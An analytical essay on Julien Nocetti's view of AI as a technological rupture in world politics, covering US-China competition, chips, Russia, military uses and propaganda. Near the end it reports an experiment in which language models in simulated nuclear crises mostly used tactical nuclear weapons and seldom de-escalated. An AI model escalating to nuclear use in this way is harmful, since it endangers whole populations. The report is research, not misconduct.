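# Julien Nocetti on AI as a technological rupture in international politics

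## Who is Julien Nocetti, and what does he mean by a technological rupture?

Julien Nocetti is a French political scientist who works on the international politics of digital technology, and especially on how the Russian state uses it. In November 2019 he published a study, *Intelligence artificielle et politique internationale*, on what artificial intelligence (AI) would do to relations among states. In the subtitle he calls AI a *rupture technologique*, a technological rupture; the word in the English abstract is "breakthrough". Nocetti held that AI was already a lever of power, above all for the United States and China, and that it was changing both war and propaganda. Worldwide rules for AI did not yet exist, and he wanted the European Union to find its own way of making them.

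Nocetti wrote when expectations for AI were high. Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, had advanced quickly since about 2012, and governments were hurrying to announce national plans for it. Russia adopted its plan in October 2019, and was only the thirtieth country to do so, as he noted in *The Outsider* (2020), his report on Russian AI.

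### Career and writings

Nocetti earned his doctorate at INALCO, the Paris institute for oriental languages, and was a researcher at the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri) from 2009 to September 2019. Ifri, a think tank founded by Thierry de Montbrial in 1979, chooses its own research topics, is funded largely by private donations, and publishes studies and a quarterly journal, *Politique étrangère*. Nocetti left its staff two months before his AI study came out and went to teach at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, the French army's officer academy, until 2023. He remains an associate researcher at Ifri. According to Ifri's page *Julien Nocetti*, he is now an adviser on digital, cyber and technological affairs at the French foreign ministry's policy-planning centre (CAPS).

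Nocetti first made his argument about AI in 2017, in a short piece for Le Monde, *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics*. In it he outlined most of his later study, arguing that AI has both civilian and military uses, that it aggravates existing rivalries, and that technology moves faster than diplomacy. He concluded that governments, companies and civil society should write the rules together, as they had for the internet, and that the West would probably not lead alone. Some of the piece is cruder than his later work. He repeated an American estimate that AI might put half of workers aged 25 to 54 out of a job by 2050, and he judged that China was gaining the upper hand because Donald Trump had cut federal research budgets. Two years later he told foreign-policy analysts to set aside the most extreme forecasts about work and warned them against treating China's rise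 in AI as inevitable.

In the summer of 2018, Nocetti edited a set of articles on cybersecurity for *Politique étrangère* and wrote the *Introduction* (2018), which covers hacking and conflict between states but not AI. The journal also published articles on AI that year, by Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, and by Jean-Christophe Noël. Nocetti made his own argument about AI in the 2019 Ifri study. He followed it with the report on Russia in December 2020 and a journal article on Europe's digital position in 2021.

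### The parts of the argument

Nocetti never defines "technological rupture." He uses the term for a technology whose spread has major effects on relations among states, and he treats AI as the latest in a series. The 2018 introduction already mentions that earlier ruptures confronted several generations of decision-makers with strategic dilemmas like those of cyber conflict.

Nocetti begins by describing AI as a collection of applications, such as facial recognition, language processing, computer vision and self-driving cars. All are meant to do tasks much faster, either by quickly giving a human decision-maker crucial information or by letting a machine carry out an operation that people used to perform. Sensational essays and part of the expert literature had instead treated AI as a single technology with one set of consequences. Treating it this way reduces debate to one big hope or fear.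 He thought this had happened, because public argument had fixed on the end of work and on killer robots while the actual technology was still full of flaws and biases.

Nocetti says AI extends the digital economy and amplifies its faults. A few very large companies already captured their users' personal data, and AI would strengthen their hold. The digital world's centre of gravity was already moving towards Asia, and AI would move it further.

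AI also depends on things that states can fight over. Nocetti lists five and gives each a part of the body:

| Component | His image | What it does for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | plasma | the material from which systems learn; command of it is a basic competitive advantage |
| Algorithms | spinal cord | decide how relevant the results are |
| 5G mobile networks | oxygen | connect the data that feed AI systems |
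| Computing power | cells | grows exponentially |
| Semiconductors (chips) | brain | central to every application |

The anatomical comparison is a bit forced, but its point is sound. A government that wants to be independent in AI needs all five, and each has its own suppliers and bottlenecks, so a dispute over telephone equipment or chip-making machines is also a dispute about AI. 5G is on the list partly because the American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese network supplier, was about a year old at the time. Nocetti adds people to these material inputs, because AI gave strategic importance to training engineers and keeping them from emigrating, which had been matters of domestic policy.

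Unlike most writers on an AI race, Nocetti argues that gaps in adoption between countries will fuel international rivalry more than how sophisticated or widespread AI becomes. In his conclusion, he says that the uses of the technology matter more than possession of it. His reasoning rests on AI being a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine. If two countries can buy the same translation and image-recognition software, but only one country's hospitals, factories and ministries reorganise their work around it, that country pulls ahead, even though neither invented the software.

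That is plausible, but Nocetti gives little evidence for it. He doesn't measure adoption or describe a case of two countries diverging because of it. Most of his figures cover AI companies, investment and chip production, so they show who makes AI. He comes closest to evidence about diffusion in his account of surveillance technology, which follows sales from country to country.

The last step in Nocetti's argument is that AI will both have an equalising effect in international politics and increase existing asymmetries. It can have an equalising effect because finished applications are cheap and spread easily. By 2019 anyone with a smartphone could make a fake video, so small actors gained means of influence that had once required a state. But the inputs are expensive, and both the inputs and the profits are concentrated. Nocetti also expected automation to erode the main advantage of emerging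 economies, cheap labour, and to bring factories back towards rich consumers, so a poor country may well lose jobs even as it gains AI tools.

### Rupture without determinism

Nocetti rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies then adapt to it. He reviews public claims about AI from several sources: Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum on the fourth industrial revolution; Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, on AI mattering more than fire or electricity; Elon Musk on a third world war; Henry Kissinger on machines that turn against their makers; and management consultants with reassuring numbers on growth. Some are optimistic and others alarmed, but he says they all share a determinist picture in which AI by itself changes the nature and geography of power.

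Nocetti instead calls AI a *facilitateur*, or enabler. A missile or a submarine has a narrow range of uses, whereas AI has a great many, and people and institutions choose among them. Technology has greatly affected international relations, but international politics also affects the pace and kind of technological change, a point he takes from the American political scientist Daniel Drezner, who had studied nuclear weapons and the internet. Washington's sanctions on Huawei, which Nocetti also discusses, are an example. They cut Chinese companies off from key components, and Beijing was investing in its own chip industry.

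He had reasoned the same way about cyber conflict. In the 2018 introduction, he complained that specialists treated cyberspace as a separate domain unaffected by ordinary politics, even though Russia's 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia surprised nobody who knew the post-Soviet region.

This is hard to reconcile with the word "rupture" and with some of the study's own sentences. In the conclusion, Nocetti writes that the merging of digital technology, robotics and AI calls into question the traditional working of the economy and of international relations. He also writes that AI breaks the link, long taken for granted in the West, between innovation and democratisation. Both claims are determinist, despite what he says about determinism twenty pages earlier. On the most charitable reading, "rupture" describes the size of the effects and "enabler" describes how they come about, through budgets,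 sanctions and choices about use. The two terms are then consistent, and the emphasis on adoption makes more sense, since governments and firms decide whether to adopt a technology.

Nocetti thinks people probably overestimate what AI will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term. He may well be right, but his claim of a rupture is hard to refute without a date. He does not call every technological change a rupture, however. In 2022 he told OpexNews, in *L’IA doit être considérée comme une série d’applications d’aide à la décision*, that the war in Ukraine had brought a notable change in the use of technology but not, in his view, a fundamental rupture.

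### Putin's remark and where he made it

Nocetti's reading of a remark by Vladimir Putin shows how he interprets what leaders say about AI, and how such interpretation can go wrong. In September 2017 Putin said that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world, and writers on AI and geopolitics have quoted him ever since. Nocetti places the remark in China, at a summit of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), and infers that Putin mainly wanted to position Russia in relation to Beijing at a time when the Chinese leadership was asserting itself in AI.

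Other French writers describe the setting differently. Thibout (2019), in *La compétition mondiale de l’intelligence artificielle*, says Putin made the remark on 1 September in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow. Miailhe (2018), in *Géopolitique de l’Intelligence artificielle*, says he was speaking to Russian students and journalists.

The record supports them. The Associated Press, in *Putin* (2017), reported the remark on 1 September, the day Putin made it to students in Yaroslavl. He was speaking at a televised lesson for the start of the school year, and the Kremlin, in *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. The BRICS leaders met in Xiamen three days later. Putin did not mention AI in his speech to them, which the Kremlin published as *BRICS Summit* (2017), or in his press conference on 5 September,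 where he talked about North Korea, Ukraine, Syria and a film director under house arrest (*Vladimir Putin’s news conference following BRICS Summit*, 2017). He may have mentioned AI in a private meeting in Xiamen.

The mistake is understandable, because newspapers around the world were still reporting the quotation during the summit. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) appeared in Fortune on 4 September, the day Putin addressed the other leaders.

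It does undermine Nocetti's interpretation, though, because the venue was his main evidence. To Russian pupils about to choose a profession, Putin's sentence sounds like a call to study science. His opening remarks support this reading: he told the pupils that other countries had larger populations and better technology, and that Russia needed qualitatively new advances to keep its sovereignty. China was presumably one of the countries he had in mind, so it remains relevant. Foreign governments could also take some of the rest of the passage as addressed to them. GantNews reported Putin as saying that nobody should acquire a monopoly in AI and that Russia, if it led, would share its technology as it did with nuclear power. But the evidence is not enough to show that his message was addressed chiefly to Beijing.

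Nocetti later came to much the same view. In *The Outsider*, he writes that Putin made the remark to students in Yaroslavl, and calls it hyperbole. He suggests that Putin, who had repeated it many times since, may have wanted to stress how urgently Russia needed to catch up. The correction doesn't affect the broader thesis of the 2019 study, which doesn't depend on where Putin made the remark.

### Is the race built on a fantasy?

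Charles Thibout, then a researcher at IRIS, another French institute of international relations, began his 2019 article in the journal *Pouvoirs* with the same Putin quotation and drew a more radical lesson from it. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AI are remaking world politics, rather than the technology itself. He does not mention Nocetti, but his argument is the most serious objection to the idea that the technology is the cause.

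Thibout points out that rivals can only race if they agree on the prize. American and Chinese leaders agree that AI is strategic and that whoever reaches the highest level of sophistication will dominate everyone else. He calls this a *vision fantasmatique*, a fantasy about technologies that politicians understand badly. Governments publish strategic plans as though a set of techniques could make them supreme. Each side has its own reasons to believe this. The Chinese leadership looks forward to a return to imperial greatness by 2049, a century after the founding of the People's Republic. The United States is worried about decline and has long tended to expect technology to solve its public problems.

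He supports this with history. The Pentagon's research agency began funding AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1962, but the funding almost stopped in the mid-1970s for lack of results. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project with an initial 850 million dollars. The Americans, afraid that the Japanese would succeed where they had failed, responded with a billion-dollar programme before anyone knew whether the technology would work. The Europeans and the British started programmes too, and the results were again disappointing.

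Thibout's best evidence is how China entered the present race. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a strategy for offsetting Russian and Chinese military progress with new technologies, notably AI. Beijing paid little attention to AI for the next couple of years, partly because the Americans did little to follow up their announcements. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at go. Go is a Chinese game with old ties to military thought, and the Communist regime had made it a national emblem. The match drew Beijing's attention to AI in a way the American strategy had not. Seminars multiplied in the party and the army, and in July 2017 the government published its national AI plan.

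On this account, companies help keep the belief alive and profit from it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Pentagon's innovation board while he sat on the board of Google's parent company, and then chaired the national commission on AI and security that Congress created in 2018. The five largest American internet companies spent more than 64 million dollars on lobbying that year. Of their 450 lobbyists in the 2017–2018 session of Congress, 364 had held government posts. Thibout concludes that competition between states is only half of what is going on, because many governments can get the technology only if these companies agree to supply it.

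Nocetti concedes much of this. The study opens with warnings about hype and polarised debate, and in it he calls Putin's sentence a prophecy and accuses the Chinese authorities of encouraging an exaggerated idea of their strength. The subtitle of a podcast he recorded that April places AI "entre effet de mode et complexité", between fashion and complexity. By 2020, in *The Outsider*, he was close to Thibout's wording when he wrote that belief in AI's almost unlimited potential was fuelling competition between the powers. In the OpexNews interview he blamed the Davos forum and heads of state with martial maxims for turning AI into a myth between 2017 and 2019. His own study dates from the end of that period and shares some of its habits. The 148 billion dollars he gives as the funding of China's AI plan is very close to Thibout's figure for the target size of the whole Chinese AI industry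 in 2030.

Nocetti does not concede that belief drives the competition. Data, chips, engineers and the gains from early adoption would be worth competing for even if every leader took a sober view of AI. If Thibout is right, the money and the rivalry should both decline when expectations fall, as the money did in the 1970s, whereas Nocetti's account implies that the rivalry should continue because countries would still differ in what they can make and what they put to use. Thibout shows convincingly that symbols and fear set off the spending, but not that the leaders were wrong about the technology, and he himself grants that progress since 2012 had been impressive. AI systems can now do far more than those either man could observe in 2019. Thibout's account of how the race began still holds, but "fantasy" is a poor word for what the countries were pursuing.

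## How does he think AI shifts power between the United States, China and other states?

Nocetti argues that AI strengthens the United States and China and widens their lead over everyone else. Technology had been central to their disputes since Barack Obama's first term. By 2019 their aims plainly clashed, because Washington wanted to keep its technological supremacy and Beijing wanted to take it by 2030. But he also describes them as rivals that depend on each other, and that dependence has turned out to be more important than most of his statistics.

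### How China caught up

Nocetti picks out three events in China's rise. In 2014 Premier Li Keqiang gave a speech in Tianjin backing venture capital, start-ups and incubators, which the government had rarely discussed. In 2015 the government published Made in China 2025, a plan to move the economy towards more advanced products and away from foreign technology, with AI, robotics and 5G among its priorities. In March 2016 Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, which Nocetti calls a "Sputnik moment" for Beijing, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The national AI plan followed in 2017.

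Nocetti's source for the 2014 speech and the "AI fever" after the match is *AI Superpowers* (2018), by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. According to Thibout, Beijing paid little attention to AI until the Go match, whereas Nocetti thinks the match sped up a policy that was already two years old. If Nocetti is right, symbolic events like the match explain the timing of China's AI effort better than the reason for it.

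Nocetti thinks China has two special advantages. The first is cooperation between civilians and the military. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent work closely with the authorities, including the army. The second is data. China had 802 million internet users, 98% of whom went online by phone, and the state felt no restraint about collecting their data. The data train AI systems, which in turn improve surveillance, above all facial recognition. He calls China a "Saudi Arabia of data" because it has vast reserves of what he considers the century's main strategic material.

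China also wanted influence abroad. Chinese experts joined the bodies that write technical standards, and in 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a consortium led by the American technology giants. By exporting AI, partly through the New Silk Roads programme, China hoped to move from manufacturing the world's goods to engineering them.

The Chinese government's own assessment was less flattering. Its 2017 plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), counts "massive data resources" and huge demand for applications among China's unique advantages, but admits that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. Even the data advantage was open to doubt. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a January 2019 paper that Nocetti cites, notes that Google and Facebook each had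 more users worldwide than China had people.

### The American response

According to Nocetti, China's ambitions made American leaders nervous, even obsessive. They worried about AI in weapons and surveillance, quantum computers that could break the strongest encryption, and 5G networks that could connect soldiers, vehicles and robots. Yet the United States had no real AI strategy. Washington had come to rely so heavily on Silicon Valley that it could do little more than offer companies incentives, such as defence contracts and tax exemptions, to keep working with the government.

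Google showed how weak those incentives could be. Under a 15-million-dollar contract for Project Maven, it supplied the Pentagon with software to analyse drone images and make strikes on Islamic State more precise. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees publicly demanded that Google end the partnership, and two months later it agreed. Google had meanwhile opened an AI research centre in Beijing. Donald Trump and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accused the company of doing work that indirectly benefited the Chinese army. Nocetti thinks Trump's criticism was also meant to bring Google back into the military-industrial complex.

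Trump first cut federal budgets for basic research by 10%. He changed course as relations with Beijing worsened, and in February 2019 he signed an executive order intended to preserve America's lead in AI. Nocetti notes that the order left the 2017 immigration restrictions in place, although Silicon Valley recruits worldwide. The Columbia law professor Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, writes that the United States remains the main destination for AI talent, including many Chinese engineers, but that Trump's second administration is putting this at risk by reducing immigration.

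### The duopoly and its numbers

Nocetti attributes the American and Chinese lead in AI to a feedback loop. Companies in both countries hire the best experts and use data to improve their technology, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Britain, Canada and France had excellent laboratories but too little data and venture capital to start the same process.

The EU was indeed short of capital. According to the Center for Data Innovation, AI start-ups in the United States and in China each raised more money in 2017 alone than EU start-ups did from 2016 to 2018. But when the Center adjusted its overall scores for the size of the labour force, the United States had 58.2 points, the EU 24.3 and China 17.5. China's place in the duopoly therefore owes a lot to its size. This hardly weakens Nocetti's claim, since power among states depends more on totals than on averages. In 2019 he attributed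 the idea of a new bipolar order to others, including Lee, but a year later, in *The Outsider*, he called Chinese-American bipolarity in technology a reality.

Nocetti's statistics are less reliable than his general picture. He writes that China's plan was endowed with 148 billion dollars, and he repeats the figure in 2020, but this was the size China hoped its AI industry would reach, not money Beijing had set aside. Ma (2017), in *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard*, reported that China aimed to build an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or 147.9 billion dollars, by 2030. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) describes the same trillion yuan as annual revenue. In the DigiChina translation, it is the intended scale of the "core" AI industry, after targets of 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025.

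Nocetti also says, citing the consultancy PwC, that the United States and China would capture 70% of the financial gains from AI by 2030. The World Economic Forum (2017), where PwC launched its report, gives almost 70%, or $10.7 trillion out of $15.7 trillion, for China and North America. Nocetti's slip in replacing North America with the United States changes little, because the American economy is by far the largest in the region. The bigger weakness is that the figure is a consultancy's forecast.

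The slip probably came from the Brookings paper, which attributes the 70% to "the United States and China". The next paragraph of that paper also contains his figure of about 4,500 AI companies worldwide, half of them operating in the United States and a third in China. The Chinese share looks too high. China Daily reported a 2018 count from Tsinghua University of 2,028 American companies and 1,011 Chinese ones, or 20.5% of the world total. Tong (2026) reports in *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* that there were 37,664 AI companies by September 2025, of which 13,725 were American and 6,003 Chinese. The two countries' combined share was then about 52%, compared with five-sixths in Nocetti's version. These counts treat a five-person start-up the same as Google, so they can't show which country dominates.

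His figures for chips are better supported. He credits the United States and its allies with nearly 79% of world production in 2017 and China with 15%, citing a database of SEMI, the trade body for chip-making equipment. Semiconductor Digest's *Taiwan maintains largest share of global IC wafer fab capacity* (2017) put China at 10.8% of capacity in 2016. For the end of 2018, EDACafe's *Taiwan Maintains The Largest Share of Global IC Wafer Fab Capacity* gives Taiwan 21.8%, South Korea 21.3% and Japan 16.8%, so those three allies had about 60%. China was also growing fast, and SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* shows it overtaking the Americas and Japan in 2018 and 2019. But these shares measure where factories stand and how many wafers they can process. The 15% figure overstates China's strength in advanced chips under its own control, because some of the new factories in China belonged to foreign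 companies, as SEMI noted, and a wafer of simple chips counts as much as a wafer of the advanced processors that AI needs.

### Rivals who need each other

Nocetti says commentators rarely noticed how much the American and Chinese AI industries depended on each other. Baidu and Tencent had opened research laboratories in Silicon Valley and Seattle. Google had partnerships with Tsinghua and Fudan universities, and Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft had research centres in China. Scientists worked together too. The National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Indicators* show that China produced 25% of the world's AI articles and the United States 17%, and that Chinese scientists often collaborated with researchers abroad.

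The countries' ties were closest and most unequal in chips. China depended on American patents, machines and engineers, so the sanctions on Huawei could do real damage. Beijing wanted control of the whole chip supply chain by 2025, and in October 2019 it announced a fund of 26 billion euros for this. Nocetti wrote that the industry was becoming a "hostage" of the rivalry. He also expected "AI nationalism" to damage supply chains that had become fully global.

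That is roughly what happened. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed its first wave of controls on semiconductor exports to China. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, treats these controls and the release of ChatGPT a month later as the two shocks that began a new era of competition. According to Bradford, Washington restricted investment as well as high-end chips, and Beijing limited its exports of raw materials in return. The Brookings paper had expressed the hope that interdependence would give both governments a reason for restraint. Instead, each looked for what the other needed and withheld it. Bradford still expects only a partial separation because the supply chains are too closely integrated for a complete one.

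### Companies, factories and the state

Nocetti thinks AI also shifts power from states to companies. A firm that can afford the newest technology and the best researchers may become a near-monopoly within a few years. The gains go first to innovators, investors and shareholders, while workers who compete with machines grow poorer. Many governments would come to see the American and Chinese technology giants, known in French as the GAFAM and the BATX, as a threat to their sovereignty.

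Western governments were starting to challenge the GAFAM, Europeans more than Americans. He also suggests that this could separate Western states from "their" companies, to the benefit of foreign powers with predatory or hostile aims. Maven is the closest the study comes to an example. He presents the idea as a line of inquiry and doesn't explain how a foreign power would exploit the split.

The concentration has gone further than he described. Bradford puts the combined market value of the six largest American technology companies at 20 trillion dollars in January 2026. These firms now make decisions that once belonged to governments. Elon Musk withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet, fearing escalation. But Bradford insists that states keep the power to coerce. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted that the company might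 leave the European Union because of its planned AI rules, but withdrew the threat within days.

The split has not happened, partly because of the rivalry with China. Bradford writes that American companies present themselves as indispensable to the race and that legislators have been reluctant to restrain them. Since Maven, several companies have also helped Ukraine in its war. Microsoft defends it against Russian cyberattacks, and Google built an air-raid warning app for its civilians.

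His forecast that automation will bring factories back to rich countries is harder to assess. He gives no figures, and he says that American protectionism was also encouraging factories to return, so a factory's return would not by itself show that AI had caused it. Automation might also help a country with rising wages keep its factories. China's 2017 plan, for example, called for robots and "intelligent manufacturing" at home.

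### Russia as a third power

Nocetti's 2020 report *The Outsider* examines Russia's position outside the US-Chinese duopoly. Russia had good mathematicians, and its own internet platforms, such as Yandex and VK, made it less exposed than most countries to foreign companies harvesting its data. But it was short of nearly all the other resources AI requires. Its share of world chip production never passed 3% in the 2010s. In 2017 its fifty best supercomputers together had less computing power than any one of the world's top nine. It lost more than 140,000 researchers between 2005 and 2016, and a Russian developer earned about a quarter of an American salary.

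Western sanctions pushed Russia towards Chinese suppliers. After the United States sanctioned Huawei in 2019, the company bought facial-recognition technology from the Russian firm Vocord for $50 million and expanded its research in Russia. Some Russian experts complained that patents were being stolen and that Chinese firms were absorbing Russian talent. Nocetti expected Russia's dependence on China to grow for decades, though he thought Russia could keep a few niches, mostly in military technology or tools for controlling the population. Keeping foreigners away from its data did little to make up for Russia's lack of chips, money and people, which shows the limits of treating data as the key resource.

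### Data or chips?

In 2017 Nocetti thought China was gaining the upper hand. By 2019 he cautioned against taking its "inexorable" rise for granted, for four reasons. The Chinese authorities willingly encouraged an inflated view of their strength. Chinese AI served mostly the home market, unlike Chinese telephones and network equipment. Bureaucracies were fighting over AI money despite an appearance of unity. Earlier grand plans for cars and semiconductors had not made China dominant in those industries. He was not entirely consistent, since elsewhere in the same study he writes that the world's digital centre of gravity is moving "inexorably" towards Asia.

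Events since have weakened two of the reasons. China has become the world's largest exporter of cars, and Chinese AI has spread abroad through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bradford writes that more applications worldwide are now built on Chinese companies' models than on those of their American rivals, which generally keep their models closed. That is a sign of adoption, which Nocetti thought mattered most, but it is better evidence that foreigners use Chinese models than that China uses AI well. By the cruder measure of market share, Tong reports that the United States has 18.5% of the world AI market and China 10.6%, followed by Britain with 6% and Germany with 5.4%. About 70% of the market therefore lies outside the United States and China.

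Chinese models are also close behind in quality. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that, according to Williams, rivalled the best American ones. A year later Bradford still put the United States ahead but saw China catching up quickly. The American lead is far from the kind that some of Nocetti's contemporaries thought nobody could close.

China's shortage of chips has outweighed the benefit it gets from data. American companies control about 70% of the world's computing capacity for AI and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Bradford, who considers hardware America's greatest advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage to export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

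China's data have been most useful for surveillance systems such as facial recognition. A large language model needs a wide range of text, and censorship limits what Chinese developers can use. American companies can draw on users all over the world. Nocetti therefore put too much weight on China's 802 million internet users, though he was right to call chips a neglected part of the competition.

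The shortage has not kept Chinese developers from building good models, but it limits how many they can train and how many users they can serve. Releasing the weights is a sensible response, because users then run the models on their own machines. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to build a machine with general human-level intelligence. Releasing the weights fits that aim too. Washington has relaxed the controls somewhat. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved customers in China.

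## How do states use AI for war, influence and surveillance, and why are there so few rules?

Nocetti calls AI a "constellation" of dual-use technologies, which serve both civilian and military purposes. Software that recognises objects in images can help a doctor, a drone operator or a police force. This makes AI harder to regulate than a missile, because a government can't ban the military use without deciding what to do about the other uses. He worries most about AI in war, propaganda and surveillance, and states were using it for all three before they had agreed on any rules.

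### Faster decisions in war

Nocetti writes that AI may make military innovations possible but is not one itself, a distinction he takes from the American political scientist Michael Horowitz. Nocetti's point about adoption therefore applies to armies too, since an image-recognition program becomes militarily useful only after an army has built it into its drones or staff work and trained people to act on the results.

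AI lets commanders act faster. An army has to find a target, decide what to do about it and strike. Software shortens the first two steps, so one side can make more decisions per minute than the other can answer. Nocetti imagines an army saturating a theatre of operations in this way and calls it the blitzkrieg of tomorrow. He bases this on a 2018 interview with a military official in Rennes and gives no example. He is more cautious about the results, writing that AI would speed up combat without making wars shorter and would amplify the existing features of urban and irregular warfare.

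AI had also been part of nuclear deterrence for decades, helping to detect threats, plan the transmission of launch orders and guide missiles. Nocetti thought machine learning could improve early warning and strengthen air defence, jamming and cyber operations, which are non-nuclear ways to deter an enemy.

Nocetti expected the modernisation of American and Chinese forces to worsen the security dilemma between them, in which one state arms to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and neither gains any security. He doesn't explain how AI would make this worse, but his account suggests that each government has reason to assume the worst because it can't count the other's algorithms as it might count missiles, and much of the research is civilian.

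Nocetti writes in his abstract that military applications are generating an AI "arms race". In the body of the study he makes the claim more cautiously, in the French conditional, which writers use for things they have not confirmed. His evidence is that China and the United States had spent billions of dollars on autonomous weapons. He also reports that some specialists expected several races, because the technology changes quickly and states depend on private companies for algorithms. Researchers he interviewed in Brussels and London in 2019 thought that Western officials and experts had come to treat the race almost as an axiom. These researchers wanted to discuss the effects on whole societies instead. Nocetti doesn't choose between these views. The doubts fit his argument better than the abstract does, because if using AI matters more than possessing it, weapons spending is a poor measure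 of who is ahead.

### A revolution in war?

A year before Nocetti's study, another Ifri researcher offered more precise terms for these changes. Noël (2018), in *L’Intelligence artificielle révolutionnera-t-elle l’art de la guerre ?*, distinguishes a "revolution in military affairs" from a "military revolution". In a revolution in military affairs, a new technology changes tactics and leads armies to develop new concepts, units and equipment. A military revolution also changes politics and society. For example, when artillery and a renewed infantry transformed European warfare in the seventeenth century, only states could pay for the cannon and the soldiers, so states grew stronger.

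Noël, a former air force officer, agreed with Nocetti that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a decisive weapon. He expected it at first to extend the revolution in military affairs of the 1990s, in which American commanders covered the battlefield with sensors and combined the data. He thought a military revolution might follow if armies automated widely. He cited simulated air combat in October 2015, in which a program called ALPHA beat an experienced fighter pilot every time and reacted 250 times faster, but he admitted that nobody had shown this superiority outside a simulator. He expected AI to do best at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, where objects are fewer and follow more regular rules than on land. He also thought its speed might favour the attacker, reversing Clausewitz's maxim that defence is the stronger form of war.

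In *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) surveys the wars fought since then in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. She directs Ifri's centre on the geopolitics of technology, and she cites Nocetti's report on Russia as evidence that by 2015 Moscow had adopted a policy of gradually withdrawing people from the battlefield. In April 2026 Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. In June a Ukrainian drone manufacturer revealed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier.

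Yet the war in Ukraine is also a war of trenches and attrition, in which armies gain ground metre by metre. Drones threaten anyone who moves along the front, much as machine guns and artillery did in 1916. So far this supports Nocetti's forecast that AI would speed up fighting without shortening wars, and counts against Noël's suggestion that it would favour attack.

The war in Iran comes closer to Nocetti's blitzkrieg. In their campaign of February and March 2026, the United States and Israel struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a successor to the project that Google abandoned. On the first day they also bombed a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged as such. A person who must approve hundreds of targets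 in a day has little time to notice that a file is out of date, though armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old information long before AI. De Roucy-Rochegonde finds the same problem in Gaza, where operators of the Israeli program Lavender had a few dozen seconds to validate each target. People tend to trust a machine that handles more data than they can, a tendency known as automation bias, and human control then shrinks to a veto that they seldom use.

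De Roucy-Rochegonde concludes that AI is changing the nature of war. For Clausewitz, only the character of war changes, meaning its weapons and methods, while its nature as violence in the service of a political aim, amid danger and chance, stays the same. But she argues that because war is an act of human will, AI changes its nature if it weakens the judgment and responsibility of the people who wage it.

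Her evidence that human judgment is eroding is strong. Her larger conclusion follows less easily, since governments still chose to fight these wars for political reasons, and people still died in them. She also points out that none of the wars was between two powers equally equipped with AI. To suggest what such a war might look like, she cites an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games, and the models tried to de-escalate after an enemy strike only 18% of the time. These results are a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, but they don't show how governments would use the models.

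Noël's military revolution is perhaps the better description, because the balance between states and other actors is shifting. Nocetti told OpexNews in 2022 that AI which acts directly, in cyber operations or by engaging weapons, was within reach of the great powers alone, because it demanded so much money and sophistication. Two years later the Ukrainian start-up Swarmer had AI-coordinated drone swarms at the front. By de Roucy-Rochegonde's count, 469 non-state armed groups used drones in attacks in 2025, whereas ten had access to armed drones in 2010. (Most of these drones need not contain any AI.)

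Companies have gained influence too. In March 2026 the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. De Roucy-Rochegonde says the company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. The designation also shows that a state can retaliate against a supplier that refuses such use.

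### Propaganda and deepfakes

"Computational propaganda" combines social networks, user data and machine learning to send each person a different message. The data show what a person fears or likes, an algorithm selects the people most likely to respond, and the network delivers the message and records their reaction. Nocetti thought such campaigns would be hard for victims to control and for governments to attribute, partly because states such as Russia subcontracted the work to private or semi-private groups. He saw this propaganda as part of a wider change in conflict, in which rivals target each other's societies and advanced weapons no longer decide the outcome.

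Nocetti's main examples are deepfakes, videos in which AI makes people appear to say or do things they never did. In the method he describes, one algorithm produces fakes while another tries to detect them, and this competition improves the fakes. The algorithms needed a lot of footage to learn from, so the usual subjects were presidents and film stars.

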